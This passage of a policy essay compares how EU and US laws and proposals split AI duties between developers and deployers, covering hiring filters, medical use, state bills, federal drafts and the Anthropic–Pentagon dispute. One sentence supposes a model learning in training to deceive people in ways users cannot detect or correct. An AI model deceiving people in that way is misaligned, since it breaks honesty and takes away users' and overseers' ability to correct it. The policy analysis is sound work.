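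Under the regulation, the provider of a system intended for intimate images should also include a reliable way to collect and show the consent of the person depicted. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that a model cannot determine by itself whether that person has consented.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

An employer might instead skip the recruitment firm and ask an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on one. The chatbot company is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the employer comply. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes sufficient documentation, information about known limitations and failure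 modes, and access for testing.

The chatbot company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that does so anyway has all the duties of a provider and no right under this rule to the chatbot company's help. That is fair to a large employer with lawyers to read the contract, but a small one may not realise that it has become a provider.

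Fine-tuning can also turn a customer into the provider of a new general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission's guidance of July 2025 limits this to certain modifications, as a rule of thumb those that use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. Dolphin's makers needed far less to change Qwen's answers about Xinjiang. Hacker and colleagues would instead use the change in risk, which is harder to measure but more relevant.

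Hacker and colleagues also suggest that companies can avoid the question by changing a model's instructions or connecting it to a database instead of fine-tuning it. But Litvak's phishing tests showed that these changes can alter a system's safety as much as fine-tuning does.

### American laws and drafts

The United States has no comparable federal law, and most of the important state laws and federal drafts bind developers alone.

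| Law or draft | Developer | Deployer | Information that must pass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Plan for and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down models it controls | No duties | Safety plans, to the state | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | No duties | A public report on each new model, including its intended uses | In force since January 2026 |
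| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No duties | Incident reports, to the state | Applies from January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Document intended uses | Notify people before important decisions and explain adverse ones within 30 days | Documentation, to the deployer; notices and explanations, to the person affected | Due to apply from January 2027 |
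| Great American AI Act | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including those of internal use | Left to the states | The framework, to the public | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Not yet known | Not yet known | No text published by mid-September 2026 |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill's shutdown duty applied only to models that companies directly control, so it would not have covered downloaded copies.

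In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Gavin Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or relied on sensitive data. This objection from context of use applies better to hiring and medicine than to the harms SB 1047 addressed. A model that can help someone make a weapon of mass destruction is dangerous whether that person reaches it through a hospital's service or a retailer's. Newsom had a stronger argument that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law focused on the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

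A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept many of the disclosure requirements but dropped the shutdown duty and the duty of care. Like the RAISE Act, it would help officials investigate a dangerous model but would do little for a job applicant whom an employer's hiring filter rejects.

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 act gave both developers and deployers a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops this duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay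 it. Byte Back (2026) adds that the law has exceptions for developers that use such tools internally or for research.

A rejected applicant in Colorado will learn more than before, but this law will not require the developer or the employer to test the filter for bias. Discrimination law will still apply, though the Workday case shows that applicants may struggle to prove discrimination if nobody has collected the data.

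### Development for Congress, use for the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they handle risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They could pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

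Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, so states could not add protections as new dangers appeared.

The draft would leave the regulation of hiring filters and medical advice to the states, which makes sense if states understand local uses and a single federal standard spares developers from complying with fifty state ones. The line between development and use is harder to draw when a duty involves both. Colorado requires developers to document their tools so that employers can use them properly. A developer could argue that this requirement regulates development, and Colorado could reply that it regulates use. If the developer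 won, employers would keep their duties but lose some of the information they need to carry them out.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. Citing a Reuters report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the bill would give developers a duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. If it overrode state laws on use as well as development without replacing them, the result would be close to the development-only position.

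### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the most advanced AI through rules that apply to large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks. They think models and uses are both poor triggers for such rules.

One objection to thresholds like SB 1047's is that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics because it spent longer reasoning. Training computing power is also hard to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason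 not to look for it.

Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm or to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own one model that carries out plans well but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has such knowledge. Each could pass its own test even if the two together posed a serious risk.

Rules on use have different problems. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users usually cannot detect or correct this. Legislators also cannot foresee most uses of a general-purpose model, and rules broad enough to cover them can be expensive. Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affected access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed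 an assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

One proposal would apply rules to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities, dangerous behaviour and its precautions, so nobody would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

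The Hugging Face break-in supports this proposal because rules triggered by a model's release would have missed OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but rules triggered by the company's spending would have applied. The proposal is weaker if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, and recommend investing in more resilient infrastructure.

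They do not propose regulating companies alone, and they accept that some rules on use may be justified. A company-wide rule would be a better way to govern OpenAI, but it would not stop an employer from setting a hiring filter's cut-off too high.

### Duties that follow the model

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) proposes requiring developers that sell a general-purpose model for high-risk applications, such as hiring or medicine, to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The customer building the application would then take full responsibility for it. Engler argues that testing through an API is inferior because some methods require the model itself and developers charge for every use.

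With the weights, the recruitment firm could apply the repair that Karvonen and Marks found for hiring bias. But Engler acknowledges that the proposal does nothing to prevent malicious use and probably makes it slightly worse. Each customer would hold a copy that someone could steal, and the developer could no longer correct or switch off every copy. The proposal would also relieve the developer of responsibility for faults it can repair more cheaply than anyone else.

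Under the revised Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the original provider must allow access for testing in some cases but can keep the model's weights. This is less risky than handing over the weights, and it still allows others to find many faults, though they can't always repair them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dividing duties is harder when the developer and deployer of an AI system disagree about who may limit its use. Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

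Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

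The context objection gives the Pentagon a reasonable argument for setting the limits itself, because the Pentagon knows the mission, the other safeguards and the law that binds its officers, and it answers to an elected government. But Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, and a supplier can ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. Neither ruling settles which of them should set the limits, because the California case was decided on retaliation and the appeal on security.

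The appeals court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep control over the models they offer. Such control lets a developer stop a dangerous system, but also interfere with a customer's lawful work. The AI Act would not resolve the dispute either, since it excludes military uses. Congress could resolve it by setting its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon regardless of who supplied the model.

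### Gaps between the parties

When two organisations share responsibility, each may do less because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of dangerous errors, a careless one catches 50%, and the developer and the hospital miss errors independently.

| Who checks | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Both, carefully | 1% |
| One of them, carefully | 10% |
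| Both, carelessly | 25% |

Dividing a duty badly can be worse than giving all of it to one party, because two careless checks are worse than one careful one. The best reply is for the law to assign each party specific tasks instead of telling both to keep the system safe. It could require the developer to test a model for confusion between similar medicines and report the results, and require the hospital to make sure that a nurse reads every answer about a dose. An inspector could then check each task separately, and neither party could excuse a missed task by blaming the other.

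This still depends on good information. Teichmann observes that a firm building a product relies on the developer's documentation being complete. If it omits a known weakness, the firm may design the wrong safeguard and pass the mistake on to the hospital. A duty to disclose failure modes helps with faults the developer knows about. For faults it doesn't know about, the hospital's reports must reach the developer, as Article 26 requires for serious incidents.

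### Deployers without expertise

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that HB 1709 would have made deployers answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Europe's AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding.

A hospital's lack of technical expertise is a good reason not to make it evaluate a model's training, but a weaker reason to exempt it from all duties. Many of its duties concern things it understands better than the developer does, such as staffing, patients and medical guidelines. Hospitals already follow rules about medicines without employing the chemists who designed the drugs. The law can require the developer to provide usable instructions and the hospital to show that its staff can follow them.

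Deployers may also lack the data to check for bias, as New York's audits showed. The 2026 amendments let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data about race, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Small employers will still have too few applicants for a reliable comparison, so the recruitment firm may need to combine results from many customers.

### The cost of two sets of duties

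The total cost of a duty on deployers grows with the number of deployers, so dividing duties can be cheaper if the developer passes on information that each deployer would otherwise have to gather. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 employers each spend $5,000 assessing the same hiring filter, for a total of $50 million, and $4,000 of each assessment goes on identical questions about the model. If the developer answered those questions once for $1 million and shared the answers, each employer would spend only $1,000 assessing its own cut-off and staff, and the total would fall to $11 million.

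The saving is smaller when developers often change their models or each employer uses a different combination of tools. Exempting low-risk uses would also cut costs, but narrower laws are easier to avoid. An employer in Colorado may decide that its filter does not "materially influence" its decisions, much as employers in New York could decide whether the city's audit law covered them. Requiring employers to record why they claim an exemption, and to show a regulator the record on request, would cost much less than a full assessment and make the exemption harder to abuse.
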